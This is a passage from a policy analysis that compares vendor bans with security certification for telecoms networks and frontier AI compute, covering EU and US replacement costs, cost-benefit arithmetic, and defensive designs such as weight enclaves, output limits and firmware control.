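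The limited evidence comes from governments and is mixed. In January 2025 the FCC responded to Salt Typhoon by ruling that carriers have a legal duty to secure their networks against intruders. It withdrew the ruling in November, while it was extending its restrictions on Chinese equipment. This looks like bans displacing security requirements, but the FCC said that the ruling was unlawful and ineffective and that carriers had voluntarily promised improvements. Similarly, under the published guidance for the 2026 router listing, a foreign maker can obtain an exemption without a laboratory test. Germany, however, kept its certification deadline while making prohibition easier, which shows that a government can use both certification and bans.

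If a ban leads a buyer to drop its checks, the harm depends on where the risk comes from. Suppose that, of 1,000 machines, a compelled supplier would tamper with 10 and other attackers would compromise 40, and that the buyer's checks stop half of the other attacks but none of the supplier's tampering. The buyer starts with 30 compromised machines. A ban on the supplier reduces that to 20, but if the buyer then drops its checks, the number rises to 40, which is worse than before the ban. If the supplier would instead tamper with 30 machines and other attackers would compromise 20, the ban would reduce the number from 40 to 20 even if the buyer dropped its checks.

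False reassurance may also last longer from a ban than from a certificate. A certificate is a specific claim about a specific product, so a researcher who breaks the product can show that the claim was too strong, as happened with Infineon's chips. The case for a ban depends on the replacement supplier being safer than the excluded one, and hardly anyone has a reason to test that once the excluded equipment is gone.

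## What bans and assurance cost

Bans and assurance both cost money that a buyer could spend on other precautions. Most of a ban's cost comes early, when operators replace equipment that still works, though prices may also stay higher because fewer suppliers compete. Assurance is cheaper at first, but the cost recurs with each new product and most new versions.

### Two estimates of the EU proposal

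The best-documented cost estimates are for the EU's proposal to remove high-risk suppliers from telecoms networks, and they differ widely. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) puts the cost of replacement at €3.4–4.3 billion a year for three years, roughly €10–13 billion in total. GSMA Intelligence's *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks* (2026) puts it at €30–40 billion, plus about €8.5 billion in higher equipment prices between 2027 and 2030.

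The Commission calculated its figure in four steps:

1. EU operators spent €5.3 billion on 5G radio equipment and €0.9 billion on 5G cores in 2024. The Commission assumes the same spending on radio equipment in every year from 2019 to 2027, and on cores from 2023.
2. It assumes that high-risk suppliers sold 40% of this equipment until 2022 and 32% afterwards, which comes to about €18.5 billion.
3. Spread over a three-year removal period, that is €6.2 billion a year.
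4. Operators replace 10–15% of their equipment every year anyway, so 30–45% would go within the three years without a ban. Deducting this share leaves €3.4–4.3 billion a year.

The method is easy to follow but crude. The Commission concedes that operators probably spent less in the early years than in 2024, which would make its figure too high. The figure is also too low in other respects, because the calculation leaves out fixed networks, which the proposal covers alongside 5G, and assumes that replacement equipment costs no more than the original. The main text presents labour and decommissioning as included in the figure, but the annex with the calculation describes them as possible extras.

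GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' association, instead asked seven operator groups what replacement would cost them. Together they have nearly half of the EU's mobile connections. Their answers averaged €42 per connection, and the upper estimate applies the survey averages to every other operator in the EU. The lower estimate assumes that operators would pay nothing if a database of network launches showed that they had not used a high-risk supplier in the past ten years. The upper estimate is probably too high, because 71% of the surveyed operators had launched a network with equipment from a high-risk supplier, compared with only 51% of the others.

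| | European Commission | GSMA Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Networks covered | 5G mobile | Mobile, fixed, and transport (the links between sites) |
| Replacement, all networks covered | €10–13 billion | €30–40 billion |
| Replacement, mobile only | €10–13 billion | €16–22 billion |
| Data | Total EU spending and market shares | Seven operator groups' own estimates |
| Routine replacement | Deducted | No deduction in the published method |
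| Installation | Possibly extra | Included |
| Higher prices afterwards | None assumed | About €8.5 billion, 2027–2030 |

About two-thirds of the gap between the midpoints of the two estimates comes from fixed and transport networks, which the Commission left out. Much of the rest may come from routine replacement, which the Commission deducted. Without that deduction, the Commission's figure would be €18.5 billion, within GSMA Intelligence's range for mobile networks, though the two estimates don't cover quite the same items.

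Critics cited in CybersecAsia's *Questions over industry influence surface as EU considers forced removal* (2026) also object that GSMA Intelligence overlooks routine upgrades. They have a point, because the full price of a new base station overstates the loss from scrapping an old one early. An operator that scraps a base station after seven years of a ten-year life loses three years of use, but the new one will last well past the date when the old one was due for replacement.

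The seven groups that supplied GSMA Intelligence's data also sponsored the study, and they would have to pay for the replacement. GSMA opposes the proposal on the operators' behalf, and operators are already asking for compensation, according to TechRadar's *EU's Huawei purge could cost taxpayers a staggering €40 billion*. A high estimate supports both efforts. GSMA Intelligence says its conclusions are independent and not an official GSMA position. The operators' figures deserve some weight because operators know what is in their networks, while the Commission could only infer it from market shares. For mobile networks, the true cost is probably between the two estimates. For fixed and transport networks, only GSMA Intelligence's estimate is detailed, and nobody without an interest in the result seems to have checked it.

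The Commission analyses the benefits less well than the costs. It expects the remaining suppliers to gain €2 billion a year in sales and calls the result a net benefit for the economy. But that money comes from operators, and the suppliers have to spend much of it making the equipment. Europe gains only the profits and wages that would otherwise have gone abroad. Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps* reports that the European Parliament's research service also found gaps in the Commission's analysis, although it thought the case for reform was strong.

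A third estimate, by the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU and the accountancy firm KPMG, is many times larger, at €367.8 billion over five years across all 18 critical sectors (Gao 2026, *EU Plan to Replace Chinese Technology May Cost USD433 Billion, Report Says*). The chamber represents companies that the law could exclude. The estimate includes €146.2 billion of direct losses, which cover both new hardware and write-downs of the old and so may count part of the same loss twice. It also assumes replacement in every sector, but the Commission would first have to identify the sensitive equipment in each one. Asked about the estimate, a Commission spokesperson said that security concerns, not economic ones, were behind the revision (Tar 2026, *Security concerns, not economics, drive cybersecurity rules revision, EU Commission says*).

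### Higher prices and scarce substitutes

GSMA Intelligence estimated the €8.5 billion using a method that competition authorities use to screen mergers. It treated the ban as if the remaining suppliers had absorbed the excluded suppliers' customers, and calculated how far they could then profitably raise prices. It applied the resulting increases, 24% for mobile equipment, 19% for fixed and 10% for transport, to nearly €42 billion of planned purchases. If the largest remaining supplier took over all the excluded suppliers' sales, mobile prices could rise by 43%.

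The method leaves out new competitors and the possibility that smaller suppliers will expand. GSMA Intelligence acknowledges this and warns readers not to judge mergers between mobile operators by the same method alone. European operators have long wanted regulators to allow such mergers, and Strand Consult's *Fact-Check* accuses the study of contradicting GSMA's usual positions on competition. Strand Consult isn't neutral either, because the Commission's estimate relies partly on its market-share figures. Still, some price rise is likely where two or three suppliers are left.

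The cost of a ban depends on the product. Three high-risk suppliers have 70% of the world market for the equipment that connects homes to fibre networks, and GSMA Intelligence expects that without them Nokia would be the only large supplier left in Europe. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, said in March 2026 that mobile operators could move faster than other sectors because alternatives existed. She added that suppliers from a single high-risk country provide 70–80% of the detection equipment in ports and airports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EU Cyber Resilience Will Reshape Global Product Security Standards* (2026). A quick ban on this equipment could leave customs officers without working scanners.

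Retaliation could add costs that neither EU estimate includes. In April 2026 China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures under its foreign trade law if the EU discriminated against Chinese companies, Global Times reported. The cost might fall on companies outside telecoms, such as a German car maker that loses sales in China because of a rule about base stations. Nobody can estimate the cost accurately until China chooses a target, but the threat reportedly led the member states to drop country designations.

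### Replacement in the United States and Britain

Early estimates of a ban's cost can be far too low, as the American replacement programme shows. In September 2020 the FCC expected removing Huawei and ZTE equipment to cost about $1.8 billion, of which at least $1.6 billion would qualify for reimbursement, according to Nextgov's *FCC Estimates Replacing Chinese Telecom Equipment Will Cost at Least $1.6 Billion* (2020). The commission later approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion. Part of the increase came from wider participation, since the first figure relied on companies that had volunteered information, and Congress later let larger companies apply.

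Congress had provided only $1.9 billion, so the FCC could at first cover about 39.5% of approved costs. Many small carriers could not afford to start or finish the work until Congress allowed the FCC to borrow the missing $3.08 billion, which it did in March 2025. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) also cites equipment shortages, worker shortages and bad weather as obstacles.

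Most carriers had until 8 May 2026 to finish. By mid-June they had certified 53 of the 126 main projects as complete, up from 13 in December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Most of the others received extensions. The FCC had approved $1.49 billion of claims by the end of May, so the final bill is still unknown and could be lower than $4.98 billion. The delay also reduced the benefit, because much of the equipment that Congress considered a threat was still in use more than six years after it ordered the removal.

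Britain's programme is also unfinished. In July 2020 the government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers expected this decision, together with earlier restrictions, to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. BT, one of the largest operators, expected to spend about £500 million. The government does not appear to have published what operators have spent. It moved the deadline for removing Huawei from network cores from January to December 2023, and BT did not fully meet the later date.

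### Who pays

British operators pay for removal themselves. In the United States, the federal government promised to reimburse smaller carriers, and in September 2026 the FCC repaid its Treasury loan with the proceeds of a spectrum auction (Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026)). The public still pays, because the Treasury could otherwise have kept those proceeds. In the EU, the Commission estimates the cost at no more than €6.5–8.3 per mobile subscriber per year for three years and considers it unlikely that operators would pass it on to customers. GSMA Intelligence also doubts that operators could raise prices much, and expects them to build less instead.

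In 2023 Denmark's Centre for Cybersecurity ordered TDC NET, the country's largest digital-infrastructure operator, to remove Huawei equipment that increases the capacity of its fibre network. On 24 June 2026 the Eastern High Court ruled that the order amounted to expropriation and told the state to pay the company 80 million kroner (about $12 million) of the 195 million it had sought. As Xu (2026) reports in *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*, the court emphasised that TDC NET had built the network in good faith since 2011, that it had to replace practically all of it, and that the order applied only to TDC NET.

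The judgment applies the Danish constitution, so courts elsewhere may decide differently. But it suggests that governments could face compensation claims if they do what the Advocate General wanted in the Elisa Eesti case and assess particular equipment before refusing it. The more closely an order is tailored to one operator, the more it resembles the kind of intervention for which the Danish court awarded compensation.

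Operators that expected full compensation, however, would have little reason to avoid a cheap but risky supplier. A government could reduce this problem by compensating them only for equipment they bought before it warned them about the supplier.

### The continuing cost of assurance

The public cost of certification is small compared with the cost of replacing equipment. The Commission estimates that each additional EU scheme would require about €460,000 a year at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and five supervisors in each member state. Together these would cost about €8 million a year, less than 0.3% of the Commission's estimate of the annual cost of replacing 5G equipment. According to the European Parliament, ENISA would also need a larger budget, averaging €49 million a year from 2028 to 2034, but most of the agency's work is unrelated to certification.

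Companies pay more than the authorities do. The Commission found that certifying a cloud service costs between €5,000 and €160,000. An audit of an organisation's security costs about €30,000 on average. The Commission considered making such audits compulsory for 16,700 large organisations in critical sectors, at a one-off cost of €501 million, but preferred a voluntary scheme.

Hardware evaluations cost more. Laboratories rarely publish their prices, but a developer seeking a first Common Criteria certificate at level 4 will probably spend several hundred thousand euros and wait about a year. Much of this money pays for the developer's own work on documents and fixes. These fixed costs favour big suppliers. If an evaluation costs €300,000, it adds €3 to the price of each server for a maker that sells 100,000 of them and €600 for one that sells 500. Strict certification can therefore reduce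 competition too, though less abruptly than a ban.

The cost of assurance recurs because each update needs a new review. Suppose a core network has 20 certified products, each product gets a new version every three months, and each review costs €50,000. The reviews would cost €4 million a year. If each review took three months, the operator would always be one version behind, and attackers could study the fixes in the new version while the operator waited to install it. That delay may do more harm than the fee. An authority can avoid the delay by letting operators install urgent fixes first and reviewing them afterwards, but then the operator runs unreviewed code until the review is finished.

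A shortage of laboratories adds to the delay. Germany had only three for its NESAS scheme a year before certification became mandatory. If each could complete ten evaluations a year and suppliers submitted 60 products at once, the last supplier would wait two years. The Commission says that new schemes have also been slow to develop, taking four years or more on average.

Destructive testing adds the cost of the hardware it destroys. Dismantling 300 servers, as in the earlier sampling example, would destroy €3 million of hardware at €10,000 a server. At €300,000 each, a plausible price for a server with eight advanced accelerators, the loss would be €90 million, excluding laboratory fees.

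These expenses are part of a much larger security budget. A study published by GSMA (2025) found that mobile operators worldwide spend $15–19 billion a year on core cybersecurity. Operators complain that overlapping rules waste some of this money. They would save money if several countries accepted the same certificate. The Commission estimates that a company certified under one EU cloud scheme instead of four national ones could save up to 25% of its recurring costs.

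### India's camera tests

India's rules for surveillance cameras show that mandatory testing can hold up trade much as a ban does. Since April 2025, makers of internet-connected cameras have had to submit hardware, software and source code to government-approved laboratories before they can sell new models in India. The rules apply to makers from every country, but concern about Chinese surveillance was a major reason for them. In 2021 a minister told parliament that government institutions used a million cameras from Chinese companies.

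Reuters reported in May 2025 that hundreds of applications were pending. The laboratories had completed only a few dozen tests under the new rules, one of them for a foreign company. Foreign makers complained that there were too few laboratories, that factory inspections took too long, and that officials were examining sensitive source code. Some of these problems could have been normal for a new scheme, and internet-connected cameras have had enough security flaws to justify testing them. But a maker that can't sell its new models for a year may lose its distributors to Indian competitors, even if every camera eventually passes.

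Reuters also reported a complaint from the Chinese company Xiaomi that its application could not proceed until it supplied more details about two contract manufacturers in China. Xiaomi said the laboratory had told it that this requirement applied to applicants from countries that share a land border with India. If Xiaomi's account is correct, the scheme combined a technical test for all applicants with an extra requirement based on origin. A delay like this is harder to challenge in court than an open ban, because the company has no decision to contest.

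### When a measure is worth its cost

Suppose a measure costs *C* and is meant to prevent a loss of *L*. Without the measure, the loss has a probability of *p*, and with it, a lower probability of *q*. The measure saves (*p* − *q*)*L* on average, so it is worthwhile if

*p* − *q* > *C*/*L*

A measure that costs €1 million to prevent a loss of €100 million is worth its cost only if it lowers the probability of that loss by more than one percentage point.

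This example and its figures are invented. A government is deciding whether to exclude a supplier from its mobile networks. It estimates that a wartime shutdown of those networks would cost the country €40 billion, and that the chance of one over the next ten years is 4% if the supplier stays and 1% if it is excluded.

| Situation | Cost of the ban | Reduction needed | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
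| Equipment halfway through its life, several good substitutes | €1 billion | 2.5 points | Yes, narrowly |
| Equipment due for replacement anyway | €0.2 billion | 0.5 points | Yes, clearly |
| Equipment halfway through its life, scarce substitutes | €2 billion | 5 points | No |

If the equipment is due for replacement, the ban costs only the difference in price between the excluded supplier and its competitors. If substitutes are scarce, operators pay higher prices and wait longer for delivery. Scarcity can also reduce the ban's benefit. If the only available substitute came from another supplier that could be compelled to shut the equipment down, the chance of a shutdown might fall only to 3%, and even the first ban in the table would not be worthwhile.

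A measure that passes the test may still not be the best choice. In the first situation, an immediate ban prevents €1.2 billion in expected losses and costs €1 billion, for a net gain of €0.2 billion. The government could instead let operators keep the equipment for its remaining five years and ban them from buying from that supplier again. If the risk is spread evenly over the ten years, this would prevent half as much expected loss, €0.6 billion, but cost only €0.2 billion, for a net gain of €0.4 billion. A government that thought war more likely in the next five years than afterwards would have a better case for an immediate ban.

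The same test applies to assurance. If evaluations cost €40 million over the ten years, they would need to reduce the chance of a shutdown by only 0.1 percentage points. They might not achieve even that, because certificates do little against a compelled supplier. Evaluations could easily be worth the money for the flaws they find, but the loss from such flaws is separate and has its own probability. A government that already pays for evaluations should credit a ban only with the further reduction in risk it brings.

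The Commission's and GSMA Intelligence's cost totals, including higher prices, differ by a factor of about four. Under the rule, the reduction in probability that would justify the ban differs by the same factor. That is a smaller gap than there could easily be between estimates of how likely a foreign government is to sabotage a network through a supplier, which might differ by a factor of ten.

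## Which approach suits frontier AI compute

Frontier AI compute means the accelerators, servers, networks and facilities that developers use to train and run the most capable AI models. A developer buying it faces the same four threats as a mobile operator but can lose much more from a single theft. A ban on Chinese suppliers does less for an American developer than it did for German operators, because American companies already design most of the leading accelerators.

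### How AI clusters differ from mobile networks

Model weights are valuable and easy to carry. The American research institute RAND noted in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* that some frontier models were already a terabyte or larger. A terabyte fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a 100-gigabit-per-second network link in 80 seconds. A thief might not need the full weights, because a compressed copy can still perform well. A spy in a mobile network needs continued access to keep listening, but someone who has copied the weights no longer needs access to the cluster.

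Frontier AI compute may also face stronger attackers. Thiergart and colleagues plan for operations comparable to those of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of published research, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The Common Criteria level that makers of ordinary servers can afford only tests resistance to far weaker attackers.

The size of a cluster gives its owner some advantages. Engineers can compare thousands of servers of the same model and pick out one that behaves differently. A developer that orders 100,000 accelerators can also demand designs and source code that a small telecoms operator would never see. But Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to approach chip makers while a chip is still being planned, because security features take years to develop and nobody can add them to finished silicon.

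Delaying the use of AI accelerators is expensive. At $30,000 per accelerator, the price Baker and colleagues use for Nvidia's H100, 100,000 accelerators cost $3 billion. If they stay useful for four years, each idle day wastes about $2 million, and a three-month evaluation would waste almost $190 million. Three months would also be too long for critical security updates, including firmware updates, which RAND recommends installing on production systems within seven days. Under a slow certification scheme, a developer could meet that deadline only by installing updates first and reviewing them afterwards.

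Repairs are another complication because each one gives somebody a chance to install an altered part. Hardware in a large AI data centre fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson.

### RAND's security levels and the SL5 draft

RAND defines five security levels, each meant to withstand a stronger attacker than the last. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, SL2 professionals who attack opportunistically, and SL3 criminal groups and insiders. SL4 is meant to stop routine operations by the most capable states, and SL5 those states' highest-priority operations.

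At SL3, RAND recommends buying servers and other devices only from suppliers that a review has found relatively secure. These suppliers should be reputable and independent, with no allegations of espionage against them. The criteria resemble a vendor ban because they apply to the supplier rather than the product, but they do not mention nationality. They are also loose enough that a cautious buyer might avoid Supermicro because of the unproven story about spy chips, even though that story portrayed Supermicro as a victim.

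A good reputation can also mislead. RAND cites Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought the company and gained access to classified information from dozens of countries over many decades. A customer that banned American and German vendors would still have allowed Crypto AG, unless it had discovered who owned the company.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft turns SL5 into detailed requirements, which they hope AI laboratories can meet by 2028 or 2029. It builds on NIST controls under which reviewers consider a supplier's foreign ownership, control or influence. It also requires evidence about the product. Before accepting a delivery, the developer tests a sample of accelerators to check three things:

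- The server's main processor cannot read the accelerator's protected memory.
- The accelerator produces valid attestation reports.
- The accelerator rejects unsigned firmware.

These tests show whether the security features work. A chip with a dormant implant could pass all three, because none of them is a search for implants. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass every other protection.

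OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the draft, though being acknowledged does not mean they endorse all of it. Neither company appears to have publicly committed to detailed rules on where its hardware comes from. The think tank IFP has proposed a national programme to reach SL5 that includes hardware security.

### Six parts of a cluster

A ban on Chinese suppliers would hardly affect an American developer's choice of accelerator. Nvidia and its main rivals are American, and TSMC makes most of their leading chips. Developers in other countries may see a risk in American suppliers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 accelerator, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. Chip imaging might expose a change made at the fab, but it would not expose an implant in the design itself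 or an order to the designer from its own government.

The **BMC** deserves more attention than its price suggests. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* calls BMCs and other management systems a "blast radius multiplier" because a compromise there can spread across a cluster. A ban based on vendor nationality would not have kept out the MegaRAC flaw, since MegaRAC's maker is American. Source code review is much more useful here. A large buyer can also commission boards that run OpenBMC, an open-source alternative, and sign the firmware with its own key, so that the board maker can't push an update without the buyer's consent. Flaws in the code and implants in the BMC chip remain possible, so the operator should still isolate the management network.

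A **network card** can often read the server's memory directly. American companies, including Nvidia and Broadcom, supply many of the cards in AI clusters, so a ban again changes little. Attestation can cover the card's firmware, but encryption offers better protection. If the accelerators encrypt their data before it reaches the card and block the card from accessing their memory, a compromised card can read only encrypted data. Thiergart and colleagues require both protections for accelerators that handle the weights of the most sensitive models. They note that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators fall short because their memory isolation depends on a protected mode of the main processor, the kind of dependence that TEE.fail exploited. Even with perfect encryption, a compromised card could still drop data and stall the training run.

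A ban matters more for **switches**, at least outside the United States, because Huawei and other Chinese companies sell them to data centres. But there are good substitutes for a ban. Encryption protects the data that passes through a switch, and reviewers can examine its firmware. The Foundation for American Innovation warns, however, that the enormous traffic inside a training cluster makes it less practical to inspect data in transit. The main remaining danger is an update that disables every switch at once, though a developer could buy from two makers to keep part of the cluster running.

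A ban probably achieves most for **power equipment**. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, describes AI data centres as dependent on some components made in China, which an adversary could tamper with or stop supplying. IAPS wants governments to map these dependencies and then end them. Batteries, transformers and power converters are likely examples, since China makes all three in large numbers. This equipment doesn't process model weights, so the main harm would be loss of service, but attackers could also use it to reach the data centre's network. RAND cites the attack on the American retailer Target, in which intruders reached the company's network through the heating and ventilation system and exposed the financial data of 110 million customers. Technicians can check that power equipment works without an internet connection and contains no undocumented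 radio, but they would struggle to find a failure programmed for a date three years away.

A rule against final assembly in China would change little for complete servers shipped to the United States, because most already come from Taiwan and Mexico. It would affect the boards and modules inside them more, if someone could trace where each was made. Component certificates and comparisons between servers can expose swapped parts, but custody controls protect better against a bribed factory worker or an agent who opens the box later, as American officials did to hide trackers.

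### American plans and rules

American policy currently leans towards exclusion. In its *2025 AI Action Plan*, the White House demands that AI infrastructure be "free from foreign adversary" hardware and software, according to Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*. The law firm expects the Commerce Department to issue any rules for data centres. R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* reads the prohibition as covering all the physical systems that support AI development. The prohibition would then include power equipment, for which the case for a ban is strongest, but would do little about the risks in American-designed accelerators.

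The law firm Wiley writes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* that agencies are already banning some foreign-made equipment used in data centres, and gives the FCC's Covered List as an example. The list's 2026 entry on consumer routers does not apply to such equipment, though other entries may.

Rules for military systems are closer to assurance. Eclypsium's *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* describes a June 2026 presidential memorandum meant to stop any foreign adversary or commercial entity from disabling or altering a system in the field without authorisation. That would apply to American suppliers as well as Chinese ones. Eclypsium also cites section 1513 of the fiscal year 2026 defence act, in which Congress ordered a security framework for AI purchases that addresses counterfeit parts and tampering. Eclypsium sells hardware checks, so it has an interest in a strict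 reading of both.

Civilian developers have no comparable standard yet. Guo and Tomlinson write that AI data-centre security lacks established standards, and their own draft covers the computing environment but leaves the supply chain to a related project. A ban on adversary hardware could therefore take effect before anyone has agreed how to test the replacement hardware.

### The Pentagon's trusted foundries

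The US Defense Department has long relied on approved chip makers. In 2004 it arranged secure access to IBM's advanced chip production, and it later accredited other companies as trusted suppliers. These companies had to protect their premises, vet staff and control who handled the chips.

The arrangement depended on a commercial company keeping the same owner and staying in the same business. In 2015 IBM transferred its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, which was owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced generation of chips. The department could still buy chips from an accredited plant, but not the fastest ones.

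From about 2020, defence officials promoted an approach they called zero trust or quantifiable assurance, in which the department would buy chips from commercial plants and collect evidence during design, manufacture and testing that nobody had altered them. The strongest reason for this was access to better technology. But the measurements may not be good enough to replace a guarded plant, and accredited companies stood to lose the value of their investments. In the defence act for fiscal year 2020, however, Congress called for supply-chain standards that also took account of company ownership and manufacturing location.

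AI developers face the same choice, because an accelerator from an old but closely guarded plant would be too slow to compete. They also have less help, since private companies can use the Trusted Foundry programme only for government contracts, according to Thiergart and colleagues, who think it could be useful for some components. The department's experience shows why a buyer of advanced chips may have to accept plants it doesn't control. It is weaker evidence that measurement makes those plants safe to use, because the department does not appear to have published how many altered chips its methods have caught or missed.

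### Checking chips that a rival chose

A buyer can at least choose its suppliers. An inspector checking whether another country obeys an agreement on AI can't, and may have to rely on chips whose designer, manufacturer and operator are all under orders from the government it is inspecting. Baker and colleagues consider how such an inspector could gain confidence in the hardware:

1. The maker discloses the relevant parts of the design.
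2. Inspectors strip and scan a random sample of chips to check that they match it.
3. Other specialists search the disclosed design for backdoors and ordinary flaws.
4. The parties cancel the maker's firmware-signing key and give signing authority to somebody the inspector trusts.

The fourth step is particularly useful to an ordinary buyer, since it removes a compelled supplier's easiest route to every machine.

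Baker and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could speed up the scanning by dismantling several copies of a chip at once, each down to a different layer, or by scanning only the security module. They regard much of the process as technically ambitious. They based their proposals on published research and 18 expert interviews, not on a trial with current accelerators.

They see more promise in separate monitoring devices, such as network taps that record a sample of the data passing between chips. A tap can be simple enough for both sides to examine thoroughly, whereas an accelerator's designers have to prioritise speed. A tap is also cheaper to replace. If four million accelerators had a flaw that nobody could repair, replacing them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

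In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical access can often substitute for immature technology. Inspectors can count chips and install cameras without waiting for secure accelerators. They also propose limiting communication between groups of chips. A group of 128 might exchange data quickly internally but only slowly with the outside, which is enough to answer text queries but not to contribute efficiently to a large training run. A developer can use a similar limit to keep its model weights from being copied out.

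### Designs that assume some hardware is compromised

A developer that can't rule out an implant can limit what the implant could do. Thiergart and colleagues propose a network with no outside connections, containing smaller "weight enclaves" that hold the most sensitive models. Only approved code runs in an enclave, and separate hardware limits how much data can leave.

An output limit protects the weights by slowing theft. The time a thief needs is the size of the weights divided by the permitted output rate. In RAND's example, a server may send out 400 kilobytes an hour, so a terabyte would take 285 years. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size, but a tenth would still take more than 28 years. The limit holds even if an implant controls every server in the enclave, provided that the limiting device is sound and the data has no other way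 out.

The limit has to apply to the whole enclave. RAND also suggests letting individual researchers take out a gigabyte each per month, with perhaps 50 accounts. An implant that used all 50 quotas could send out 600 gigabytes a year, enough to remove a tenth of a one-terabyte model in two months. RAND's own example of an acceptable total is far lower, at 1% of the weights a year.

A strict limit suits a research cluster better than a public service. A service that sent customers a million tokens (fragments of words) a second, at four bytes each, would transmit a terabyte of text in less than three days, so a limit high enough for the service would do little to protect the weights. Training across several sites is also difficult. Thiergart and colleagues would confine each enclave to one facility and have people carry larger transfers on encrypted drives, which they admit might make some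 training infeasible.

An implant might also transmit by radio, so the draft calls for shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, across a wide range of frequencies.

For connections between sites, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers and both validated under a US government standard. An attacker then has to defeat both to read the traffic. If each device had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that both were would be 0.25%. But if both makers used the same chip, and it had a 3% chance of containing a backdoor, the combined risk would be at least 3%, so the buyer also has to check for shared parts and code. Using two devices also makes an interruption more likely, because either one can cut the connection. With independent 5% risks, the chance that at least one is compromised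 is almost 10%.

Baker and colleagues suggest running the same calculation on devices from different suppliers and comparing the results, which would reveal a backdoor that alters results on only one device. Repeating every job would double the cost, but a developer could repeat a random 1% of them. The chance of catching at least one spoiled job would then be about 99% if an implant spoiled 500, but only 1% if it spoiled one. Different chips also round numbers differently, so an attacker could hide small changes within the normal variation.

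Some secrets are too small for an output limit to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers techniques for improving AI systems, some of which a person could pass on in a short conversation. An implant limited to 400 kilobytes an hour could still send out the text of a short book in that time. Isolation doesn't prevent sabotage either, because a corrupted model leaves the enclave the same way a sound one does.

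### A cluster of 100,000 accelerators

Suppose an American developer is buying 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers and considering three policies. A ban alone excludes Chinese-controlled suppliers and parts made in China, with no further checks. Assurance alone admits any supplier but requires independent firmware reviews, attestation and tests on a sample of servers. Combining the two excludes Chinese-controlled suppliers wherever the maker could alter or disable equipment remotely, applies the assurance measures to everything else, and adds custody controls, isolation and an output limit.

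| Threat | Ban alone | Assurance alone | Combination | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled supplier | Removes Chinese suppliers of switches and power equipment, but hardly affects accelerators | May catch altered firmware, but not withheld support or most implants in a design | Reduces exposure to Chinese orders and makes it hard to remove weights | The powers of states are well documented; how likely they are to use them here is an assumption |
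| Insider | Little effect | Catches changes made after signing and some bad code | Also requires two people for sensitive tasks | The Juniper case shows the danger; the benefit of the controls is partly assumed |
| Interdiction or substitution | Little effect | Catches altered firmware and some exchanged parts | Also restricts who handles the servers and inspects them on arrival | NSA documents and counterfeit cases are good evidence; nobody has published a success rate for AI servers |
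| Unintended flaw | Helps only if the replacement has fewer flaws | Finds many flaws before attackers do | Also makes the remaining flaws harder to reach | The strongest evidence, from real flaws and code audits |

Even the combination would probably not find a few well-hidden implants. If an attacker had altered ten servers, a laboratory would have to dismantle about 3,240 servers, according to the sampling formula, for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten. At $300,000 each, that would destroy $970 million of hardware. An output limit costs far less and makes it much harder for any altered server to send out the weights, even if nobody finds it.

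If the developer can afford only a ban or assurance, the choice depends on how much of the risk comes from compelled suppliers. Let *s* be that share of the total risk, and *b* the fraction of it that a ban removes. Assurance removes a fraction *a* of the same share and a fraction *d* of all other risk. If the ban has no effect on the other threats, it is the better choice when

*s* > *d* / (*b* − *a* + *d*)

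Suppose that a ban removes 75% of the risk from compelled suppliers, while assurance removes 15% of that risk and half of the risk from other sources. The ban is then better only if compelled suppliers account for more than about 45% of the total risk. These figures are invented, and no public data would give a developer reliable ones. For American accelerators, a ban on Chinese suppliers removes almost no risk, so assurance is better whatever the compelled suppliers' share. For a Chinese-made power controller with a remote connection, that share and the fraction of it that a ban removes could both be high enough to justify a ban.

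An American developer should therefore start with isolation, an output limit and control over its own firmware, and exclude risky suppliers as it buys new power equipment and switches. A European developer has the same reasons to do this, but it also depends on American accelerators and can't end that dependence by choosing another supplier. Isolation can reduce its risk of theft, but if support were withdrawn, it would need spare parts, the right to sign its own firmware and engineers who can maintain that firmware.
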